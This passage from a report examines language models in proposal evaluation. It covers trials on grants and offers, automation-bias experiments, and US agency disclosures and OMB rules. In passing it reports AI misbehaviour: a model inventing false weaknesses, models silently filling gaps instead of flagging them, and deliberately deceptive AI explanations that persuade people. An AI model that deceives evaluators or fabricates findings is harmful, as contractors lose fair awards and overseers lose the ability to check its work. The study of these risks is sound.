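Ding and colleagues then checked both rankings against the papers that scientists later published from the accepted proposals. Their measure is higher when the publications come from highly ranked proposals. On one beamline, the model's ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474. On another, the scores were 0.542 and 0.514. They conclude that the model was no worse than the experts at finding proposals likely to lead to publications. But a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5, so neither ranking seems to have been much use for predicting them. Rejected proposals led to no experiments, so the test could not show whether the model or the experts would have chosen better among all the applicants.

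The model wrote a reason for every choice, but the researchers did not check whether the reasons were true. They also asked the model only about scientific merit. A contracting officer who copied their prompt would leave the definition of merit to the model, although the FAR requires evaluators to use the solicitation's stated factors.

### Checking offers against explicit rules

Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026), in *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, tested a system that shows more of its working. They ran it on purchasing documents from Merseburg University of Applied Sciences, a public university in Germany. The system had to decide whether a PDF was a valid offer or another kind of document, such as an invoice or a delivery note. It did not judge the offer's quality, so the task is closer to a compliance check than to an evaluation.

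The researchers defined eight properties that help identify whether a document is an offer. Seven are evidence that it is, including an offer number, a period of validity and payment terms, and the eighth is any sign that the document is something else. For each property, the software retrieves the most relevant passages, and a language model rates the property as absent, partly present or clearly present, giving its confidence and the supporting evidence. The software converts this answer into a truth value between 0 and 1.

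A second component, called a logic tensor network, combines the truth values using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, the truth of "A and B" is the truth of A multiplied by the truth of B, so if "has a clear validity period" is 0.9 true and "has payment terms" is 0.8 true, the two together are 0.72 true. The researchers wrote six rules by hand. Under one rule, a clear validity period and payment terms together imply that a document is a valid offer. Under another, strong signs of an invoice or similar document imply that it is not a valid offer.

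The test set contained 200 documents, averaging about two pages each, of which 70 were valid offers. One of the researchers labelled the documents, partly in consultation with university staff. In the table, precision is the share of accepted documents that were valid offers, recall is the share of valid offers that the system accepted, and F1 combines the two.

| Approach | Precision | Recall | F1 |
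|---|---|---|---|
| Logic network without a language model | 0.862 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| Larger language model alone | 0.850 | 0.933 | 0.884 |
| Smaller language model with logic network | 0.832 | 0.929 | 0.874 |
| Smaller language model alone | 0.897 | 0.816 | 0.843 |
| Text patterns with fixed rules | 0.755 | 0.882 | 0.807 |

The best result came from a version that learned the truth values from the documents' text without a language model. The leading scores are too close to rank with confidence, since each varied by about 0.04 to 0.06 between test splits. At the rates in the table, the combined system would wrongly reject about five of the 70 valid offers and accept about 13 documents that were not offers. In a human check, most of these 13 turned out to be invoice-like documents with headings that resembled an offer's.

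The combined system lets an official see the rating for each property, the passage behind it and how well each of the six rules fits the document. If the system reports that an offer has no validity period, the official knows which claim to check. However, the system makes the final decision with a simpler formula that weighs signs of an offer against signs of another document. It only reports the fit of the rules alongside that decision, so a rule on the screen may not be the reason for the result.

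Haufe and Stolzenburg also give no accuracy figures for the individual properties. Traceability helps a person find a false entry, such as an incorrect "no validity period," but it does not make false entries less common.

### Scoring grant applications

Grant applications resemble contract proposals more closely, because experts judge their quality against published criteria. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, along with the scores from reviewers and funding panel members. The researchers ran six open-weight models in a secure environment. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, with each score averaged over ten runs.

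An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Sweden's public-access law makes such applications available, but funders elsewhere usually keep them confidential. The table shows the rank correlations from both studies.

| Applications | Model with experts' average score | Model with individual experts | Experts with one another |
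|---|---|---|---|
| UK grants, initial reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| UK grants, panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Swedish fellowships | 0.22 on average, 0.33 at best | not reported | 0.62 between panels |

The figure of 0.26 is not comparable with the 0.24 between reviewers, because an average of several reviewers contains less noise than one reviewer's score and is easier to match. The model agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than they agreed with one another. The panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which may partly explain why the panel members agreed with one another more. The Swedish panels' figure comes from only 26 applications.

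From this result, Thelwall and colleagues also calculated that a person who followed the model would pick the better of two applications 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This assumes that the reviewers' average is right. The models saw only two sections of each application, so they might do better with the whole application. The researchers conclude that the scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel, but could help to pick out the weakest applications or replace one initial reviewer.

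Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. In one funding call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so it gave almost every application a similar, fairly high score. A funder can still use such scores if it only needs to rank applications, but a federal evaluation board needs more than a ranking because it must assign ratings with defined meanings and document what supports them.

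### Finding planted flaws

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of weaknesses. The researchers took six real UK computer science proposals and damaged them in 42 ways, for example by inflating a budget, removing key staff or setting an unrealistic timetable. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, then reviewed the damaged proposals, and three other models judged whether each review had identified the flaw.

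The reviews detected 21.2 percent of the flaws. The model did best when it reviewed the proposal section by section, with an average detection score of 0.29, where 1 means it found every flaw and a partial match counts as half. It scored 0.17 both when it read the whole proposal once and when it acted as a much more expensive "council", playing five reviewers, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, and then combining their views.

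The score varied widely by type of flaw. It was 0.41 for mismatches between the proposal and the funding call, which the researchers created by altering the call, and 0.06 for unclear writing. No review noticed missing explanations of abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues suspect that models fill such gaps from context instead of reporting them. An evaluator might find this helpful in a summary, but it could also hide a real weakness.

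These figures measure missed flaws, but the study also offers some indirect evidence about false criticism. Experienced grant reviewers rated how far they agreed with individual claims from human and model reviews. They agreed with praise more than with criticism in both cases, but the link was stronger for model reviews. The correlation between a claim being positive and reviewers agreeing with it was 0.26 for human reviews and between 0.43 and 0.73 for the three model set-ups.

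Negative claims were also far more common in two of the set-ups, making up about 42 percent of claims from the single reading and 48 percent from the section-by-section review, compared with 17 percent from human reviewers. The section-by-section review therefore found the most planted flaws and also produced the highest share of criticism, but the study does not show how many of its extra criticisms were false. Disagreement with a criticism does not prove it false, since a reviewer may accept the facts but think them unimportant. Each rater also saw only one section of a proposal and could not have known if a supposedly missing detail appeared in another.

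### Screening and compliance checks

Other trials asked models for a yes-or-no decision. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that screened 959 proposals to an Indian national programme for fit with its priorities. A committee had sent 323 of the proposals on to expert review. The language-model system would have excluded 175 of those 323, while a simple keyword method would have excluded 68.

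This is not a clean comparison of a model with keywords, because the researchers had added fixed rules to the language-model system that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. Some of the 175 exclusions may therefore have come from the rules rather than the model. Specialists had also written the keyword list for this programme. The study does not name the model, and its main input was the proposals' objectives rather than their full text. The result still shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure for screening, since the language-model system was right about 72 percent of all proposals but excluded more than half of those the committee wanted.

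According to Sandström and Thelwall, the Spanish foundation la Caixa reduces this risk by having two people quickly review the applications that the model scores lowest. It rejects an application at that stage only if both reviewers also consider it weak.

Portugal has put models into regular use. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One helps officials check about 80,000 claims for home energy improvements. It extracts details such as the invoice value from the supporting documents, compares them with the claim form and flags any mismatch for a manual check.

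In a test on 200 claims, 88 percent of about 7,000 checked fields were accurate, which leaves roughly four faulty fields per claim. The researchers describe most of the faults as minor or easy to spot, but some officials lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors and false alarms. Productivity rose by about 20 percent. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent, which the researchers attribute to fewer mistakes and more consistent decisions. The study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed.

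The second Portuguese system summarises companies' applications for export funding, which run to more than 50 pages. The similarity between its summaries and officials' own was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1 before officials had the tool, and 0.99 afterwards. Officials were probably using the tool's text by then, so the later figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The model also classified the activities for which companies wanted money. Its answers matched the officials' about 70 percent of the time and matched the companies' own descriptions more often. In source selection, the same tendency to follow companies' descriptions could produce unsupported strengths.

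### Variation between runs, prompts and orders

A model can give different scores to the same proposal on different runs. Thorne and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. The correlation was 0.14 for the single reading, 0.11 for the council and 0.50 for the section-by-section review. About 86 percent of the variation in single-reading scores was therefore noise. Repeated scores for the same text had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale, enough to move a proposal between "very good" and "excellent".

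The wording of a prompt also affects scores. In one of the UK funding calls, Gemma gave an average score of 4.82 with a long set of instructions and 4.41 with a short one. That gap is about as large as the typical difference between applications. Two evaluators on the same board who wrote their own prompts could therefore give the same proposal different scores because their prompts differed.

Thelwall and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging scores over several prompts and runs. An evaluation board needs written findings, which cannot be averaged. Ten runs may produce ten different lists of weaknesses, and someone still has to decide which weaknesses are real.

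These trials did not measure order effects. In a pairwise comparison, a model might favour whichever proposal comes first in the prompt. Ding and colleagues do not report checking for this by swapping the order, which would have doubled the number of comparisons. The trials also do not show whether models prefer longer proposals or text that another model wrote. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants could start writing for the AI instead of for experts. Offerors would have the same incentive, and a tool that rewarded length or machine-like prose would be applying an unstated criterion.

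Most of the models in these trials were small or are now old, partly because confidentiality limited several research teams to models that ran on their own or a funder's machines. Newer models may well score more accurately and consistently, but better scores would not show whether the reasons the models gave for them were correct.

### Why matching scores do not make the reasons true

Suppose that, in the help-desk example, the human evaluators and the model had all rated Alder's technical approach "good". A study of scores would record perfect agreement, even if the model's reasons included the false claim about next-business-day service. If the evaluators copied that claim into their report, the matching scores would not help the agency defend the claim.

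In the Swedish study, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it received only the titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it received the full texts. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses" for this reason. A model can apparently match experts' rankings moderately well without seeing an applicant's detailed plan, so a matching score is weak evidence of what the model has read. Any specific criticism the model made of a plan it hadn't seen would have no basis in the text it had received.

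Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (2026) deals with banks that must check whether a seller's documents meet the conditions for payment. A system can skip a condition that the documents happen to meet and still return the correct "pass". The paper therefore argues for testing each requirement separately. A compliance checker in source selection could likewise reach the right answer about a proposal without checking every requirement.

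A difference between a model's scores and the experts' also doesn't prove that the model invented anything, because experts who read the same proposal correctly often disagree about its merit. Score agreement therefore mainly measures judgement, where an agency already has wide discretion. It provides very little evidence about the accuracy of factual claims that a protester can disprove by pointing to a page.

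A trial could measure those claims directly. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, scores a system separately on its overall decision, on each criterion and on the values it extracts from the document. It counts a false positive when the system extracts a value where human annotators found none. An agency could do the same with proposals from completed competitions. A model would write findings, and people who know the proposals would check each one against the full text and the solicitation. The share of weaknesses that failed the check would be the false-weakness rate, which the published trials lack.

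## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Agencies that say people make the final judgement rely on evaluators to notice and delete false findings. Researchers have tested similar safeguards with radiologists, pathologists, military cadets and people who screen funding applications. Apparently no published experiment has given federal evaluators a real proposal with AI-written findings, some of them false, and counted how many false ones they caught.

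Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews older research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by copying a false weakness into the board's report. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

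*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) explains that in anchoring, people start from the first judgement they see and then adjust too little as they learn more. An evaluator who first sees a tool's rating of "acceptable" may rate the proposal closer to "acceptable" than she would have alone, even if she rejects some of the tool's reasons.

### Screening real submissions with AI advice

The experiment closest to proposal review took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 real submissions on health equity should advance, using a rubric with factual and subjective criteria. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation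 and a written rationale.

Screeners who had AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. When the advice came with a rationale, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but the rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria.

Two later accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI advice with rationales improved decisions. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI advice did better than people screening alone, but that recommendations with rationales did no better than bare ones. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports newer results in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners given rationales rejected more submissions that an independent expert panel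 would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

According to both accounts, people complied more with recommendations that came with rationales than with bare recommendations, but their decisions were no better. This is a problem for source selection because a draft finding is mostly rationale. An agency could set its tool to produce only ratings, but evaluators would still have to document reasons for them. The experiment measured disagreement with a panel's decisions, though, so it does not show what share of false statements screeners noticed.

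### Whether explanations and citations help

Other experiments show how convincing a written explanation can be. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes how Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn two kinds of technical explanation of an AI's decisions into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the technical explanations alone in 93 and 90 percent of cases. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 589 participants, deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Those explanations were deliberately misleading, unlike a typical hallucination, but the result shows that readers can find a false account more convincing than a true one.

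*Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when they make checking its output much easier than doing the task alone. This is the best argument for requiring page citations, since an evaluator can open a cited page in seconds but may need days to read the whole proposal. The argument is an inference, because these experiments tested explanations rather than page citations.

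A citation also helps only if the reviewer opens the cited page and takes a mismatch seriously. In the help-desk example, a board member looked at page 22, found a training plan and assumed the page number was wrong. Citations are even less useful for a claim that the offeror "does not address" something, because no single page can confirm it.

The MIT Solve experiment offers some support for closer checking. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse activity and found that screeners who engaged more with the AI's factual reasons for rejection overrode its recommendations more often, especially when they were shown a written rationale. People who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more, so this does not prove that the extra attention caused the overrides.

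### How many errors people catch

Constantin (2026) reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that participants in a Wharton study accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions chosen because the AI would get them wrong. The questions concerned small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that people working alone answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, while people with access to the AI answered 9.2 percent correctly. It also reports that, in the first experiment, access to the AI cut the share of questions that people declined to answer from 36 to 6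 percent.

Confidence nearly doubled even though accuracy fell. Film trivia is very different from proposal evaluation, and an evaluator can consult the proposal. But access to AI also made people much less willing to admit that they did not know, and an evaluator needs to be able to write "I could not find this" instead of accepting the tool's answer.

Professionals make these mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

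| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with correct suggestions | Correct readings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions reflects both the loss of good advice and the effect of bad advice, so it overstates the harm compared with having no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a separate study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

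### Expertise, effort and warnings

Experience helped the radiologists, and other studies find that it offers some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the better-trained group's odds of showing this bias were less than a tenth of the other group's. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be very reliable.

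Of the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Federal evaluators also do real work with real consequences, so experiments on online workers may exaggerate how often evaluators would accept a false finding.

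In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, the advice influenced experts and volunteers to a similar degree. However, Lane and colleagues counted anyone affiliated with the organisation as an expert, including its financial sponsors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such advice would influence an engineer who evaluates a technical volume in her own field.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Proposal evaluators could likewise leave errors uncorrected if their tool lets them accept an AI-suggested weakness with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it.

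Warnings alone seem to do little. *Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors* (Hedgepeth and Tagatac, 2023) summarises a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues with 24 students. The researchers warned the students that a decision tool might produce false results, but most students did not double-check its output. Those who had seen the tool fail during training checked more of the information, though not all of it. The experiment was small and predates language models, but it suggests that showing evaluators real errors would work better than an on-screen disclaimer.

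When Marcoccia and colleagues used money to reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, participants sought and followed the AI's advice less and answered more accurately. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

If an evaluator reads the tool's findings first, they can anchor her judgement of everything she reads afterwards. She can guard against this by recording her own judgement before she sees the findings. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

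An experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) illustrates the role of order, although it did not involve AI advice. The researchers recruited 312 people to estimate values and showed them an anchor number either before or after the relevant information. They then measured how far each estimate had moved from the anchor towards the truth:

index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

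A lower index means stronger anchoring. The index averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. If the anchor were 0 and the true value 100, these averages would correspond to estimates of about 51 and 68, so people who saw the anchor last were closer to the true value but still well short of it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published effect size of 0.52 does not match these averages, which imply about 0.8.

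People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's can still abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they revised their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Under time pressure, the rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7 percent, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger.

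*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar order in a task where people identified aircraft. The rate of switching from a correct identification to a wrong AI recommendation was 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

These rates cannot be compared directly with the 80 percent in the Wharton study because they measure different things. The 7 percent for pathologists is a share of all their assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that they caught 93 percent of its errors. The tasks and participants also differed, so we cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement over the Wharton study came from judging first.

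In both experiments, participants had already answered the question that the AI then answered, so any disagreement was obvious. In source selection, however, a tool that lists weaknesses can raise a point that the evaluator's notes don't cover. Suppose she read Alder's help-desk proposal first and made no note of its response time. The tool's claim about next-business-day service would not contradict her notes, and she might add it as something she had missed. Judging first gives her a record of her own view, but she still has to check each new claim against the proposal.

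An AI's agreement can also mislead an evaluator. *AI agrees with you, and may increase your confidence in a wrong decision*, an Arabic-language news report from Sky News Arabia, describes MIT research on people who treat an AI's agreement as independent evidence. If the person and the AI rely on the same information, the person in effect counts it twice. An evaluator could make this mistake by pasting her draft notes into the tool and asking for its view, since the tool may repeat her error more fluently.

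### The Naval Postgraduate School study

Hedgepeth and Tagatac, two Air Force contracting officers, tested federal acquisition staff's confidence in AI-written evaluation factors for their December 2023 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The participants did not review proposals or look for false findings.

In the main survey, 24 acquisition professionals taking a course at George Mason University read a description of fuel-system maintenance work at two bases in Spain. Eleven then saw the evaluation factors from the real solicitation, and the other 13 saw factors written by ChatGPT 3.5. All 24 rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

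| Statement about the factors | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They are clear | 4.45 | 2.92 |
| They represent the required work | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| They would allow a best-value decision | 3.55 | 2.38 |
| I am confident in them | 3.45 | 2.15 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the factors before they knew who had written them, so the low scores reflect the text rather than a prejudice against AI. They complained that the AI-written factors were generic and had no clear link to the work.

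Hedgepeth and Tagatac then told participants that either a human or an AI had written the factors, which was false in about half the cases, and asked for new ratings. Two of the 13 people told it was a human raised their confidence rating, and three of the 11 told it was an AI lowered theirs. Neither change was statistically significant. In a second survey, 19 people at the school gave higher ratings overall, and the researchers did not combine the two sets of results.

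The participants' scepticism is the opposite of automation bias, but it does not show that acquisition staff would catch a false finding. Participants could see the faults in the ChatGPT factors just by reading them. A false claim that Alder offers next-business-day service is specific and relevant, and a reader would have to check the proposal to find the error. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and text from newer models is less obviously generic.

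Later work has studied the use of AI to judge submissions rather than write factors. Tores (2024), in another thesis at the school, used OpenAI models to classify proposals to a defence programme for small businesses as competitive or noncompetitive. The models showed promise but were not reliable enough for immediate use. The thesis did not test whether people could correct the models' decisions. The MIT Solve experiment tested people who received AI advice, but they worked outside government and did not have to defend each finding in a protest.

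### How people do without AI

Human evaluators misread proposals too, as people who favour these tools can point out, so an agency does not get an error-free evaluation by rejecting AI. The MIT Solve experiment partly supports this argument. In both accounts of the results, screeners with bare AI recommendations made better decisions than screeners working alone. The pathologists also made mistakes before they saw any advice, and the AI helped them correct 29 of those mistakes.

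The comparison is much weaker for factual errors in written findings. Agreement with an expert panel does not show whether a screener read a submission correctly. Song, Yan and colleagues counted factual errors in their study of scientific reviews, but they pooled comments by people and AI systems. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same proposals to evaluators who use the tool and evaluators who don't, then count the false findings in both sets of reports.

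Such a comparison should count errors in the board's final report as well as in individual notes. When two evaluators read a proposal separately, they will often misread different passages, and the board can notice the disagreement when it meets. If both start from the same AI summary, as in the help-desk example, they may make the same error and have no disagreement to reveal it. A tool could therefore make fewer mistakes than an average evaluator and still leave more of them in the final report.

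## What agencies have disclosed about AI in proposal evaluation

No public register shows which federal contracts agencies have awarded with the help of AI. Outsiders must rely on yearly lists of AI uses, notices in solicitations and official descriptions of individual tools. Agencies have disclosed software that checks a company's background, tests whether a proposal is complete, summarises documents and points out possible weaknesses. Tools that suggest weaknesses are the most likely to produce a false finding, but agencies have disclosed very little about them.

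### Background and compliance checks

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must determine that the company is "responsible", meaning broadly that it has the means and integrity to do the work. The U.S. Army's *5109.103 Policy* requires Army contracting officials to use the Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA) to help with this check. DORA takes information about the company from two government websites and puts it into a standard memo for the contract file. The Federal Acquisition Institute says DORA has about 8,000 users. The Army deployed DORA in early 2020, and the Navy and Air Force began using it that October, according to Route Fifty's *How the Army’s DORA bot cuts manual work for contracting professionals* (2020). An official told Route Fifty that DORA only fills in information and the contracting officer still makes the determination.

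DORA is robotic process automation, which repeats steps that people have defined in advance. It might copy an outdated database entry, but it does not interpret proposals and cannot invent a weakness in one. Its wide use is therefore not evidence that models are evaluating proposals, although some military writers count it as AI. An article on DVIDS, a military media site, lists it under that heading alongside large language models.

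The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, developed Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence (CALI), a tool that comes closer to evaluating proposals. GSA's *AI Inventory*, an older official list, describes CALI as a machine-learning tool for source selection. A contracting officer sends it the solicitation and the proposals, and CALI checks the format, the forms, the offeror's representations and certifications, and compliance with the solicitation's requirements. Evaluators review the results before submitting a final version.

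The last check is the riskiest because deciding whether a proposal meets a requirement may involve interpreting several pages of text. GSA listed CALI's stage as "Implementation" and was still training it on sample licence agreements, so the entry does not show that anyone used CALI to award a contract. GSA's 2025 inventory, last updated on 12 March 2026, does not list CALI. GSA may have ended the project, renamed it or built it into something else.

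### What the civilian inventories list

The 2025 inventory has 13 entries under procurement and financial management, five of them in active use. One of the five, the Solicitation Review Tool, checks whether agencies' solicitations contain required language. Of the tools still in development, one would copy data from incoming files into GSA's acquisition system, and another would sort and summarise the 20 to 50 documents that contracting officers review for each purchase. No tool is listed as evaluating offerors' proposals in a source selection.

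*Inside GSA's AI strategy* (Washington Technology, 2025) reported that GSA was looking at AI to improve contract drafting and evaluation. MeriTalk later quoted Koses, a GSA official, on the agency's study of how AI is changing everything from solicitation design to proposal evaluation.

General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap in the inventory. GSA staff can use Google's Gemini and an internal chatbot called GSAi, and GSA offers a similar service to other agencies through USAi.gov. The inventory describes these tools as aids for drafting, research and other everyday work. An evaluator could ask one of them to summarise a proposal or list its weaknesses, and the public entry would not show it. GSA's AI governance page, updated on 16 October 2026, still links to the 2025 inventory, so there is no newer one to check.

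David Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests, reviewed the inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026 and counted more than 50 uses of generative or similar AI in procurement or administrative work (Timm, 2026, *Disclosure for thee but not for me*). Agencies had labelled only one "high-impact", a federal category that triggers extra safeguards. That use, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), concerned claims adjudication and financial decisions, so it may not involve evaluating bids.

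Timm names several procurement uses without the label, including the Department of Energy's "AI for Vendor Compliance" and the Department of Justice's "Acquisition Support Tool". The most relevant is the Department of Health and Human Services' "Assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents". Evaluators record strengths and weaknesses in such documents, so the tool may well help to write findings. It is unclear from the title whether evaluators use the tool to suggest weaknesses or only to polish sentences they have written.

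Timm's total includes more than bid-evaluation tools. One of his examples is a GSA assistant for "outcome-based contracting", which GSA's entry describes as an experiment in coaching officials to write clearer requirements. Officials write these before any proposals arrive.

### Notices from defence agencies

The most explicit notice comes from the US Special Operations Command, which organises and equips the military's special operations forces. It appears in solicitation H9240026RE001, for professional services such as training, planning and programme management. Govly's copy of the listing, *USSOCOM SOF Global Services Delivery IDIQ* (2024), gives a response date of 29 May 2026.

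Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article from Timm's law firm, quotes the notice, under which the command "may employ AI" to summarise proposals, check whether they comply with requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". Government personnel will make all final evaluation judgements and source selection decisions. The notice also mentions requests for task order proposals, so the command may use AI again when it orders individual jobs under the contract.

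"Highlighting" a weakness could mean that a tool points an evaluator to page 22 for a closer look, or that it writes a complete finding with a reason and a risk. A complete finding is much easier to copy into a report unchecked. The promise about final judgements does not make clear which meaning the command intends.

The notice also calls the tool "an output-only system" and states that "Any generated report data is not saved." If evaluators keep no copy, nobody can compare the tool's output with what the board adopted.

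Other defence solicitations contain similar warnings. Timm counted "only a handful" across the government by July 2026, all from the Defense Department. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* mentions "several recent solicitations" without naming them. Neither account specifies whether the other notices allow AI to flag weaknesses or only to help with compliance checks and summaries.

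Two more documents show what defence agencies would like to buy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked companies about AI tools for every step from drafting a solicitation to evaluating proposals, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA RFI*. An Army research topic listed by HigherGov, a contracting database, calls for a tool that would search evaluation data for inconsistencies in seconds instead of weeks. This tool would check the evaluators' work rather than the proposals, so it could catch two evaluators contradicting each other but not a false claim that both had copied, as in the help-desk example. Neither document shows that an agency has used the tools it describes. The Army's FAST TRACK test, which became part of the TRAX dispute, did involve actual use.

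### The White House rules on high-impact AI

The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The White House (2025) announced two OMB memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

The memorandum reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) calls AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to programmes or critical government services, safety, and strategic assets. Its definition of AI covers generative models but excludes robotic process automation, so it does not cover DORA, which is a robotic process automation tool.

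OMB lists AI uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits and the hiring of federal employees. Contract awards are not on the list, but it is not exhaustive, so a bid-evaluation tool can still qualify under the general definition. An agency has to write a formal determination only when it decides that a listed use is not high-impact, so an agency that does not label a bid-evaluation tool high-impact need not publish a reason.

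M-25-21 does not require the Defense Department to compile an AI inventory, but its section on high-impact AI exempts only the intelligence agencies. Timm's statement that both memoranda exempt the department is therefore too broad for M-25-21. The memorandum also does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. An ordinary defence contracting office whose tool meets the definition of high-impact AI must follow the same minimum practices as a civilian agency, although the public cannot look up the tool in an inventory.

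The table lists those practices and shows how they could apply to a tool that drafts weaknesses.

| Minimum practice | Application to a tool that drafts weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on proposals from past competitions and check every weakness it reports |
| Impact assessment | Set out the purpose, data, costs and risks, obtain a review from someone outside the development team, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
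| Continuing monitoring | Check samples of its output regularly, especially after the supplier changes the model |
| Training for users | Show evaluators the errors that this particular tool makes |
| Human oversight | Give a named person the task and the time to reject false findings, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Review and appeal | Give those affected timely human review, possibly through an existing process |
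| Feedback | Let users, and the public where appropriate, report problems |

An agency that cannot inspect the model directly may test it by asking it questions and studying the answers. Such a test could produce a false-weakness rate, but the agency has to report its compliance only to OMB, and these practices do not require it to publish the rate. None of the inventories and notices described above includes one.

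Agencies had until early April 2026 to document these practices and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows.

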